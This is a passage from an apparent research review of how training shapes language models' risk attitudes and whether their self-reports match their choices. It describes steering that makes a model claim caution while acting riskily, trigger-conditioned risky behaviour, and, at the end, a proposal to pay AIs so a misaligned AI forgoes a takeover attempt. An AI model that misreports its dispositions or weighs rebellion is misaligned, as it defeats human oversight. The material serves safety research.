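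### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec tested the division on a closely related task. Their models stated the probability that an event would happen, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual result. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

The division can make training favour overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half of a group's responses say 80% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% responses score 0.118 higher. If it doesn't, they score 0.693 lower. On average they score 0.044 lower, so training should favour 80%. But the division rescales both gaps to exactly 2. The 90% responses then score 2 higher four times in five and 2 lower once in five, so training moves the model towards 90%, and then further.

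In the first experiment, a very simple model chose among 99 probabilities for events in 20 categories. With standard GRPO, it gave the lowest available probability, 1%, to every event with a true chance below a half, and 99% to every event with a true chance above a half. Its average calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

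The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and 0.036 without that division. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by it either, scored 0.038 and 0.040. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the poor calibration. Clipping did not cause a bias in either experiment.

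Stating a probability is different from choosing a gamble, so these experiments don't measure a risk attitude. But an agent that treats an 80% chance as 99% gives almost no weight to the less likely outcome. If it acted on that belief, it would too readily accept gambles with unlikely bad outcomes and reject gambles with unlikely good ones. An observer might mistake this for a taste for some risks and a dislike of others.

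### Learning more from bad surprises than from good ones

An older explanation of learned risk attitudes concerns how strongly a learner reacts to surprises. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate v of what an option is worth, and after each payoff x they move v some fraction of the way towards x. In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed using a different fraction for good surprises than for bad ones. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as

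v ← v + α(1 − κ)(x − v) if x is at least v

v ← v + α(1 + κ)(x − v) if x is below v

Here α is the learning rate (not the α in CARA), and κ lies between −1 and 1. When κ is positive, bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones.

If an option pays 0 or 40 cents with equal probability, the learner's estimate of its value stops drifting when the upward and downward moves balance, at v = 20(1 − κ). With κ at 0.2, the learner values the gamble at 16 cents and prefers a sure 20 cents, although both pay the same on average and its reward is linear in money. With κ at −0.2, it would value the gamble at 24 cents and choose it over the sure 20 cents.

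In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) gave people that choice. Sixteen participants learned the payoffs of five slot machines by playing them in a brain scanner. The design addressed two other explanations for their choices. Every eight payoffs from the risky machine included exactly four wins, so nobody had an unlucky sample, and participants sometimes had to play a particular machine, which limits the hot stove effect.

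*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reports that the model with unequal learning rates fitted people's choices better than a standard learning model or one with a curved utility. More risk-averse participants had higher learning rates for bad surprises. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers estimated the learning rates partly from the same choices that showed the risk aversion. The brain data are more independent, and they show a similar pattern. The values that Niv and colleagues estimated from activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward, also varied with risk and followed the changes in people's choices.

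*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalises the idea by applying a utility curve to each surprise. This changes the effective probabilities as well as the value of the payoffs. With suitable curves, the learner behaves much as prospect theory predicts, with different attitudes to gains and losses.

Unequal learning rates and GRPO's division lead to different choices. With κ at 0.2, a learner values the gamble with the rare +10 at −0.24 and the one with the rare −10 at −0.57, so it turns down both. Small-group GRPO with the division trains a model to turn down the first and take the second. If a trained model avoids a gamble, offering it the mirror image can therefore give some evidence about the cause.

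GRPO doesn't keep a running estimate for each option, so Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule doesn't apply to it directly. Any change to training that gave negative advantages more weight than positive ones would have a similar effect. If the sure option earns 20 and the average reward is also 20, a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 40 has advantages of −20 and +20, which average to zero. If the positive advantage is reduced by a fifth and the negative one is increased by a fifth, they become +16 and −24, which average to −4.

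### Making training risk-sensitive on purpose

Developers can also change the objective itself. One common formula replaces the expected reward E[r] with

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary expected reward. A negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a positive β to good ones. With β at −0.01 per dollar, the formula values a 50% chance of $100 at $38, the same as the CARA agent with α at 0.01, because both express the same preference.

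Delétang and colleagues looked for a rule that learns this value from individual payoffs, which Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule does not do exactly. They replaced its abrupt switch between good and bad surprises with a smooth one. For normally distributed payoffs, the estimate then settles at the mean plus β/2 times the variance, which matches the target value exactly. For evenly spread payoffs, it settled at a different value in their tests, though a higher β still gave a higher value. A developer couldn't assume that the rule would produce the intended amount of risk aversion for payoffs with a rare large win or loss.

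Other objectives differ mainly in what they count as risk. Mahajan and Seymour describe one that subtracts a penalty for variance and another that maximises conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. The two rare-event gambles have the same variance, so a variance penalty counts equally against the rare win of 10 and the rare loss of 10. But the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is −1 for the gamble with the rare win and −10 for the one with the rare loss.

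With language models, developers have also used risk-seeking objectives, to help models find new solutions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, put the exponential formula with a positive β into GRPO and called the result RS-GRPO. A response's advantage becomes

(1/β) × (e^(βr) / group mean of e^(βr) − 1)

which greatly increases the influence of the best responses in a group. They first tried the objective on a task with 100 options, where the simulated agent began with a strong preference for an option worth 0.6 although another was worth 1. With β below 4 it stayed stuck on the worse option, and with β at 4 or more it found the better one. In maths training with several small models, RS-GRPO then raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, without reducing the success rate of single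 attempts.

The "risk" in "risk-seeking" here is uncertainty about which response the model will produce, rather than the reward for that response. The options in the first task had fixed rewards, and a maths answer is right or wrong as soon as the model has written it. With right-or-wrong rewards, a positive β makes training concentrate on problems that the model usually gets wrong, but it doesn't change which answer to a given problem is best. RS-GRPO's results on maths are therefore no evidence that it makes models prefer gambles.

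The same objective would have a large effect when rewards depend on real chance. If $100 counts as a reward of 1 and β is 4, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $83 under the formula. A developer who kept this setting when moving from maths training to a trading task could train an agent to turn down a sure $80 for that gamble, which pays $50 on average.

### How other post-training shifts risk attitudes

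After training a model on a huge body of text, developers train it further in a stage called "post-training". This stage includes reinforcement learning and training the model to imitate example answers. Much of the direct evidence that post-training shifts risk attitudes comes from imitation training.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models, many of them small and freely downloadable. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. Some models bet everything and others bet nothing. Models that described themselves as risk-loving or risk-averse tended to choose accordingly, whereas Fish and colleagues found no significant link between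 questionnaire answers and lottery choices in the newer models they tested.

Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on up to 178 example conversations that showed harmless, helpful and honest answers. The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, which had the least such training to begin with:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
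| Amount staked out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Amount staked out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Share put into a stock fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training for good behaviour makes models risk-averse. Their result shows that a small amount of training on conversations that aren't about gambles can change how a model gambles.

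It is less clear that the model's risk attitude changed. The fine-tuned Mistral staked none of its $10 whether it was prompted to be risk-averse or risk-loving. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as persistent caution, but a model that had become worse at following instructions, or had learned to decline any bet, would give the same answers. Mistral's score on a separate test of sentiment classification also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training changed more than its caution. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of unrelated conversations would help separate these explanations.

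In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models at different stages of training by finding the utility curve that best predicted each model's choices between described gambles. The best curve predicted 70% of choices for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 94% for the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. Post-training seems to have made these models' choices easier to predict from a utility curve, though these percentages don't show whether it made the models more or less cautious on average.

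The same paper reports that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback fit utility curves poorly, but its comparison can't establish this. The worst fit, at 60%, was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Llama on text from its reasoning model R1, so it learned to imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning but didn't go through that training itself.

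Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a chosen risk attitude. They used a target utility curve to make choices between gambles, then trained models on those choices, either by imitation or by direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the target's choice over the alternative. For a CARA curve, the instruction-following Llama matched the target on 73% of new gambles after imitation and 92% after preference optimization. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help. So a model can learn a risk attitude through training even when it fails to pick it up from examples in its prompt. But the model never chose a gamble and received its payoff under either method, so the experiment doesn't show what attitude a model would learn from outcomes.

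### Reinforcement learning on uncertain payoffs

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the payoffs of their own choices. In each of 50 rounds, a model chose among 5, 10 or 20 buttons with unknown average payoffs. Before training, Google's Gemma 2 models tended to settle on the best of the few buttons they had tried. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter version tried only 40% of them, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions tried 65%.

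When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to work through a standard exploration algorithm, it identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. So even before any reward has changed a model's weights, its account of a good strategy can be a poor guide to its choices.

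After 30,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and its reward fell less far short of what always pressing the best one would earn. Its exploration fell during the first 10,000 updates before it rose. Adding a bonus of 1 for pressing each untried button raised the share of buttons tried further, from about 50% to 70%. Models fine-tuned on the exploration algorithm's choices performed about as well as the algorithm.

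These results differ from those of *When Greedy Wins*, in which models permanently abandoned the best option more often after training than before. The reward may explain part of the difference, since an explicit bonus for untried options directly counteracts that habit. The training setups also differ in other ways, so the results don't justify expecting reinforcement learning in general to make models more or less willing to explore.

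Schmied and colleagues did not measure risk attitude, and their main task couldn't have revealed one. In each version of the task, every button's payoffs varied by the same amount around their average, so a cautious agent and a bold one should have preferred the same button. More exploration might still change how a model handles risk, because it weakens the hot stove effect. The same training setup could test the risk attitude a model learns from reward if the buttons had equal averages but different spreads.

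## Whether a model's self-report follows when training changes its choices

After training changes how a model gambles, experimenters can ask it about its attitude to risk in a new conversation. Models that learned to take the risky option every time tend to call themselves risk-seeking. But in one study, training on worked examples of cautious choices greatly changed what some models chose and hardly changed how they described themselves. When one model was trained on a description of a cautious character instead, its self-description changed a great deal and its choices hardly did.

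### Setting up the test

The experimenter has to ask for the report in a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier choices can infer its attitude from them. The experimenter also has to distinguish the attitude the training aimed for, the one the model's choices show and the one it reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, whether or not those choices match the training target. Suppose a developer trains for a certainty equivalent of $38 on a 50% chance of $100, but the model's choices imply $45. The faithful report is then $45, not $38.

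A report can also be accurate without depending on what it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developer trained it to say so. Lindsey therefore also requires that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A simple way to check this is to train one copy of a model to take risks and another to avoid them, then see whether their self-reports differ.

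### Training a model to take every risk

In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced a version of this test that others have since reused. They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option. The right answer was always the same kind of option, but the examples never labelled it as risky or safe.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to prefer gambles such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also asked it to guess how someone had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries, and to rate its own risk predisposition from 0 to 100. Every answer counted as a correct self-description.

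Bozoukov and colleagues found that a model described itself as accurately after a very small change as after a much larger one. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is the matrix of weights in one component, the component then uses W + (α/r)BA, where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. With a rank of 1, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. The researchers compared training one rank-1 add-on in one layer, which adjusts about 18,000 numbers in a model with 9 billion, with training rank-32 add-ons throughout the model.

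For an input x, a rank-1 add-on adds B multiplied by Ax to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Because Ax is a single number, the add-on always shifts the activations along the same line, by an amount that depends on x. Bozoukov and colleagues got the same perfect score without the add-on by adding one fixed vector, known as a steering vector, to the activations.

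Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found this with a more flexible add-on. They trained Gemma 3 12B to always make risky choices or always make safe ones, using an add-on of rank 64, which could have pushed in many different directions. They then measured its push at 40 points in two texts, a training example and a description of the battle of Trafalgar. The pushes lay along almost the same line every time. For the cautious model, the words that this direction made most likely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, as well as the apparently unrelated "clarinet".

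Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk, which it used for many purposes. Shifting the model towards "risk" or "safety" is an easy way to fit the training examples, and the shift is still present when someone asks the model to describe itself.

A model may be able to describe itself correctly without examining itself. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It may answer "love" only because that word has become more likely. Training that pushes a model towards risk could similarly make it answer "risk" when asked about itself. An auditor might not mind, because the same training also changes the model's choices. But the report would then be reliable only when training had shifted a tendency general enough to affect both the model's choices and what it says about itself.

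In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model's self-report did not follow the change in its choices. They trained the model to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. It chose almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the untrained model on questions about whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. The failure isn't universal, since Betley and colleagues had better results on this task. Many useful risk attitudes are also conditional. A CARA agent's caution depends on the stakes, so neither "risk" nor "safety" describes it well.

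### Reporting how much, not just which way

A developer usually wants to know how much risk a model will take. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether models can report how strong their preferences are, though it did not test preferences about risk. The researchers invented agents that weighed five attributes of each option, and drew each weight at random between −100 and 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on a total of 5,000 example choices by these agents, without stating the weights. The weights implied by the models' new choices correlated with the agents' weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

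In separate conversations, the models then reported weights that correlated with the ones they were using. The untrained models' reports hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense about what people want. Fine-tuning them again, this time on examples of accurate self-reports, raised the correlation to about 0.75 for kinds of choices that the examples did not cover. It also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

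*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then be recalling that fact instead of observing how it decides. Later training might change the model's choices and leave the stored fact out of date.

### Steering choices and self-reports separately

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors in nine ways for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and checked which vectors changed the models' choices, self-reports or both. To build a vector, they typically recorded a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as descriptions of a bold person and of a cautious one, and took the difference between the averages. They then added that vector to the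 model's activations during other tasks. Because the same vector is added whether the model is filling in a questionnaire or playing a game, any difference in its effect can't come from the wording of a persona prompt.

The models played two games that psychologists use with people. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some bring a loss. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns more with each pump of a balloon but loses the earnings if it bursts. For self-report, the models answered DOSPERT and a general personality questionnaire, which Kocielnik and colleagues scored by how closely the answers matched the typical profile of a risk-taker.

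Any strong push can disturb a model's answers, so they also tried eight random vectors of the same strength in each model. The table gives effects in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. An effect counted as clear if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average effect.

| What the vector came from | Clear effects on choices | Median effect on choices | Clear effects on self-report | Median effect on self-report |
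|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or of a risk-taker's personality | 0 of 40 tests | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 tests | 6.6 and 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | 42.1 | Inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 6.2 | 24 of 32 tests | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on personality |

Only the vectors from instructions seemed to change both the model's choices and its self-reports, and much of their effect on choices probably had little to do with risk. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible also encourages a model to pick large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the vectors that reflected such cues, the vectors from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

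The researchers could also make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse, by adding together a vector that changed its choices and one that changed its self-reports. These combinations had the intended opposite effects in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make its questionnaire answers misleading about the risks it takes.

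The vectors from a model's own choices are harder to interpret as a learned risk attitude. For the card game, Kocielnik and colleagues compared boards where the model would turn over many cards with boards where it would turn over few. It makes sense to turn over more cards when the odds are good, so the vector may partly represent good odds rather than a liking for risk. These vectors also had only 7% as much effect on the other game, whereas a general attitude to risk should affect both the card game and the balloon game. The study is strong evidence that a model's self-report can change without its choices, but weaker evidence that a general risk attitude can change without the self-report.

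### Training on a character or on example choices

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* compares two ways of training the same models and reports both their choices and their self-descriptions. The researchers trained two Gemma and two Qwen models towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with an α of 0.01 per dollar.

For character training, the researchers wrote first-person descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The teacher was a copy of the model with the description in its prompt. The student answered 960 open-ended questions without the description, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20% more. Training moved the probability of each word in the student's answers towards the probability the teacher gave that word. None of the questions was a choice among gambles with stated odds.

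The researchers trained models on example choices using three methods from earlier work. The first fine-tuned the models on 1,000 low-stakes gambles with worked solutions that calculated the CARA utilities. The second replaced 300 of these gambles with ones in which the best options tied. The third used 600 pairs of answers to train the models to prefer a CARA answer over a risk-neutral one.

They then gave the models menus of gambles at higher stakes. One menu offered an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in either case. With this α, gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost nothing, so a CARA agent takes the option with the smaller chance of loss. To measure self-report, they asked the models whether they would make each of 1,000 statements, such as one about preferring government bonds to stocks despite lower returns.

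Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is the percentage of menus on which the model made the CARA choice, averaged over three levels of stakes. The second is the percentage of statements it answered as a risk-averse person would.

| Model | Before training | Character (best of 12 descriptions) | Worked examples | Worked examples with ties | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
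| Gemma 4 31B | 14, 51 | 91, 99 | 47, 60 | 89, 53 | 13, 52 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10, 51 | 86, 99 | 66, 67 | 59, 56 | 11, 51 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19, 53 | 39, 97 | 19, 52 | 16, 54 | 43, 55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44, 73 | 54, 72 | 69, 72 | 52, 71 | 47, 64 |

The top row has the clearest contrast. Gemma 4 31B made the CARA choice about equally often after character training and after training on worked examples with ties. But it gave the risk-averse answer to 99% of the statements after character training and to only 53% after the worked examples, barely more than before training. A model that answered "No" to every statement would also score 50%, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that a model describes itself as moderate.

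Where the worked examples raised the self-report score, the change may have had little to do with risk aversion. As a control, the researchers trained each model on an unrelated character who looks after a small town's mineral collection. This raised the two Gemma models' scores to 67% and 65%, at least about as much as the worked examples did. The worked examples also moved both Gemma models towards risk-neutral answers on a separate set of statements, and this shift was larger than the one towards risk-averse answers on this set. For Gemma 4 12B, the risk-neutral score rose from 53% to 74%.

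Character training of Qwen3.8 27B had the opposite effect from example training of Gemma 4 31B. The self-report score rose from 53% to 97%, but the share of CARA choices rose only from 19% to 39%. The phrasing of the description affected the model's self-reports much more than its choices. Six descriptions were about what the model is ("I am risk-averse"), and six were about what it does in a given situation. The average self-report score was 95% with the first kind and 66% with the second, while the model made the CARA choice on 34% and 30% of menus, respectively.

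It would be wrong to conclude that this Qwen model only talked about caution. The researchers also tested its choices in other formats:

| Format of the choice | CARA choices before training | CARA choices after character training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a longer piece of work | 26% | 97% |
| Made by calling a software tool | 57% | 100% |
| Odds given only in words | 19% | 97% |
| Splitting a budget | 11% | 86% |

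In these formats, the model chose about as cautiously as it described itself. The instructions in the menu test were to think briefly and return only a label, which may have lowered its score. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model scored 86% on the same menus when the description was in its prompt. An auditor who compared the self-report only with menu choices would have found a large gap that mostly disappears in the other formats.

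A high self-report score also doesn't show how cautious a model has become. Two of the descriptions led Gemma 4 31B to make 45% and 91% of the CARA choices, yet its self-report scores were 95% and 99%. The researchers offered the more cautious of the two models 64 gambles that a CARA agent would accept, and it turned down every one. The model trained on examples with ties accepted all 64, although it hardly described itself as risk-averse.

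Character training can't show that self-report follows choices, even when both change. The teacher's prompt described its character but told it not to disclose its traits, and the student learned to answer as the teacher would. The student could have learned the way of talking and the way of choosing separately from the same teacher. Training on examples is a better test because the examples showed only how to choose, and after that training the self-report mostly stayed the same.

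### Self-report after reinforcement learning

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested self-report after reinforcement learning, but on recipes instead of risk. Agarwal trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to leave out five common ingredients, including garlic and butter. One copy learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced those ingredients. Another learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that a recipe avoided. No training prompt mentioned a ban on the ingredients.

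The untrained model left out all five ingredients for 4% of dishes, and both trained copies did so for about 90%. Agarwal then asked each model to name ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five, the imitation copy 0.16 and the GRPO copy 0.07. Agarwal had expected reinforcement learning to preserve more of this ability than imitation, but it preserved less.

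The model may have learned a rule it cannot state, or it may fail to name the ingredients it avoids because training taught it not to write those words. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the GRPO copy included at least one of the five ingredients for only 14% of dishes, compared with 93% before training. Training seems to have suppressed the words in every context. A model that learned to avoid gambles would not face this obstacle when asked whether it prefers risk or safety.

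Agarwal argues that the model could still describe itself when asked differently, because its statements about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. That figure probably doesn't apply to the fully trained copies, which left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. In the data behind the figure, the model avoided garlic only 19% of the time.

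### What could reconcile these results

These results would make sense if self-report follows only when training shifts something general that the model uses both to choose and to describe itself. In the experiments with always-risky or always-safe choices, a general shift towards risk or safety was enough to fit every example. Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral 7B could also have shifted in a general way, since its bets and self-rating both fell after training on conversations that weren't about gambling.

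The worked examples instead taught the models to calculate CARA utilities. They can use that calculation to choose cautiously whenever they are given amounts and probabilities, in a menu or elsewhere, but a statement about government bonds gives them nothing to calculate. Some direct evidence supports this explanation. After training on worked examples, the Gemma models often responded to unrelated multiple-choice questions with long calculations and reached the length limit before naming an option.

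The questions also differed between the studies. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" needs only a one-word answer, which a general shift toward risk or safety could change, while the 1,000 statements describe particular feelings and habits. Nobody seems to have asked the one-word question of the Gemma model that learned from examples with ties, and it might have answered "safety". The training targets differed too, and "always take the risk" is much easier to put into words than a CARA curve. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same CARA choices, with and without the written calculation, and ask both copies both kinds of question.

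### The missing experiment

None of these studies rewarded a model for how its gambles turned out. Agarwal used reinforcement learning, but the reward for a recipe did not depend on chance. Nobody appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of its own gambles and then asked it about its attitude to risk.

Such an experiment could start with several copies of one model. In each round, a copy would see a few past payoffs from each of two options, choose one, and earn a reward based on a new random payoff. The options would keep changing so the model couldn't memorise which ones pay well. One copy's reward would equal the money it won, another's would follow a CARA curve, and another's would follow a curve that steepens. The training algorithm should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that step would add its own bias.

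Two more copies would serve as controls. One would earn rewards for something unrelated to risk, since even the mineral collector's character raised a Gemma model's self-report score by 16 points. The other would learn to imitate the choices of the copy trained on the CARA reward. If the imitating copy and the CARA-trained copy then made similar choices but described themselves differently, the difference would come from how they had learned.

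The researchers would also have to decide whether the model may write out its reasoning during training. If it writes that it prefers to be careful and then earns a high reward, training makes that sentence more likely along with the choice. The self-report could then change because training had directly reinforced such statements. Running the experiment with and without written reasoning would show how much of the change comes from this reinforcement.

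After training, the researchers would open a fresh conversation and ask each copy the one-word question, a questionnaire, and what sure amount it would find as good as a 50% chance of $100. They would also measure this certainty equivalent with a price list, so that the stated and actual amounts would be in the same units. Suppose the CARA copy switches to the sure amount at $38 but says it would switch at $50. Its answer of "safety" to the one-word question would not reveal this $12 gap. The researchers would still have to find out where the $50 came from, because the model could have calculated the gamble's expected value and reported that instead of describing itself.

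## Writing a risk specification and training a model to meet it

A risk specification is a statement of how much risk an agent should take, over which goods and in which situations. Without one, nobody can judge whether a model has learned the right attitude to risk. Developers can train a model to meet a specification by giving it example choices, and this works fairly well when the prompt includes the odds. It is much less clear how well it works when the agent has to find out the odds for itself.

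### What "be risk-averse" leaves open

Suppose a shop gives an agent $20,000 to spend on advertising and tells it to be risk-averse. The table lists five things the shop would still have to settle, with one possible decision for each.

| What to fix | What "be risk-averse" leaves open | One possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The good at stake | Profit, sales, computing time or something else | Dollars of profit |
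| Whose resources | The shop's money or any payment the agent receives | The shop's money |
| The degree of aversion | How much expected profit to give up for certainty | CARA with α = 0.0001 per dollar |
| The range of stakes | Whether the rule still holds for very large decisions | Up to $10,000, then ask a person |
| Odds the agent must learn | Whether doubt about the odds justifies extra caution | Treat a best estimate like stated odds |

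With this α, the agent values a 50% chance of $10,000 at about $3,800. With an α of 0.01 per dollar, it would value the same chance at $69. The value of α can't be interpreted without its unit, and a specification that also covers computing time needs an exchange rate between hours and dollars.

If an instruction doesn't specify how risk-averse a model should be, the model falls back on its default. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured that default in 12 models by asking them to choose between investment portfolios. All 12 were risk-averse, but the most cautious penalised risk nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may be why they look more cautious than the nearly risk-neutral models in other tests.

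Even a careful description can be ambiguous. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* warns that "risk-averse" alone is too vague and adds a CARA curve. But its example description applies to "the resources under my control", which could include a client's account that the agent manages.

The range of stakes matters because a client may start with small amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who lets a model manage a small sum before giving it the full portfolio. The newer models they tested grew more cautious as the amounts rose, so a model that seemed suitable in the trial could be too cautious for the manager once it controlled the full portfolio.

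"Averse" has several meanings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes caring most about the worst outcomes, ignoring very unlikely outcomes, and disliking unknown odds (which economists call ambiguity aversion).

### Whose attitude the agent should have

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to choose an agent's risk attitude. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies their attitude. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that the developer sets, or at least keeps within limits, to get good outcomes. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds couldn't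 serve both of them.

Human professions also differ in how much the client can decide. A personal assistant can agree terms with the client, whereas lawyers have to follow their profession's rules whatever the client prefers. Developers have their own reasons to limit the risks an agent takes, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal and moral liability and harm people who never agreed to the risk.

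Building a proxy also requires information about its user's risk attitude, and a user may have more than one. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, people who sampled outcomes often chose differently from people who read the odds. If the same people had done both, many would presumably have given a proxy conflicting examples to copy. I would guess most users want an agent to copy how much they dislike losing money, but not their errors about how often losses happen. To separate the two, the developer needs to know what the user believed about the odds as well as what they chose.

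### When a gap between situations is a fault

A model is faulty if it behaves differently in two situations that are alike in everything the specification says should matter. Under any sensible specification, changing its choice when the options are reordered is a fault. But a CARA agent that gambles with cents and not with thousands of dollars is behaving correctly, because the same utility curve produces both choices.

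Description–experience gaps are harder to judge, because an agent can be right to value a gamble differently when it has different evidence. An agent with an α of 0.01 per dollar values a stated half chance of $100 at $38. Suppose that instead of the stated odds, it sees a record of 20 past plays, 5 of which won, and that it initially thought every success rate equally likely. Its best estimate of the chance is then (5 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 27%, so it is right to value the gamble at only about $19.

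If 10 of the 20 plays won, the best estimate is 50% and the value should be $38 again. An agent that offers only $30 shows $8 of extra caution. This is a fault if the specification requires the agent to treat estimates like stated odds. If the specification allows some ambiguity aversion, it has to set a limit, or nobody can tell whether $8 is too much.

Uncertainty about the chance of winning matters when the agent commits to several plays at once. Ten independent plays with a known 50% chance of winning are worth $380 to this agent, ten times the value of one. If it knows only that 10 of 20 past plays won, ten plays are worth about $341, because a low true success rate would lower its chances on all ten. This extra caution follows from the CARA curve and doesn't require ambiguity aversion. An auditor who expected $380 would wrongly conclude that the agent was too cautious.

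### A detailed proposal: caution about the AI's own money

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a specification that makes an AI risk-averse about its own resources. They worry that a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended, might try to take control from humans because it has little to lose. They therefore suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money, subject to some vetting. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to forgo the attempt, while an AI that is risk-averse about resources would accept far less.

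Their running example uses CARA with an α of 0.01 per dollar. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of honouring an offer of x dollars. Utility under CARA can never exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5 however much the AI would win. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, ongoing payments of about 10 cents a day are worth that much. An AI that was 90% sure of being paid would accept about $82 in total. If the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no offer is large enough.

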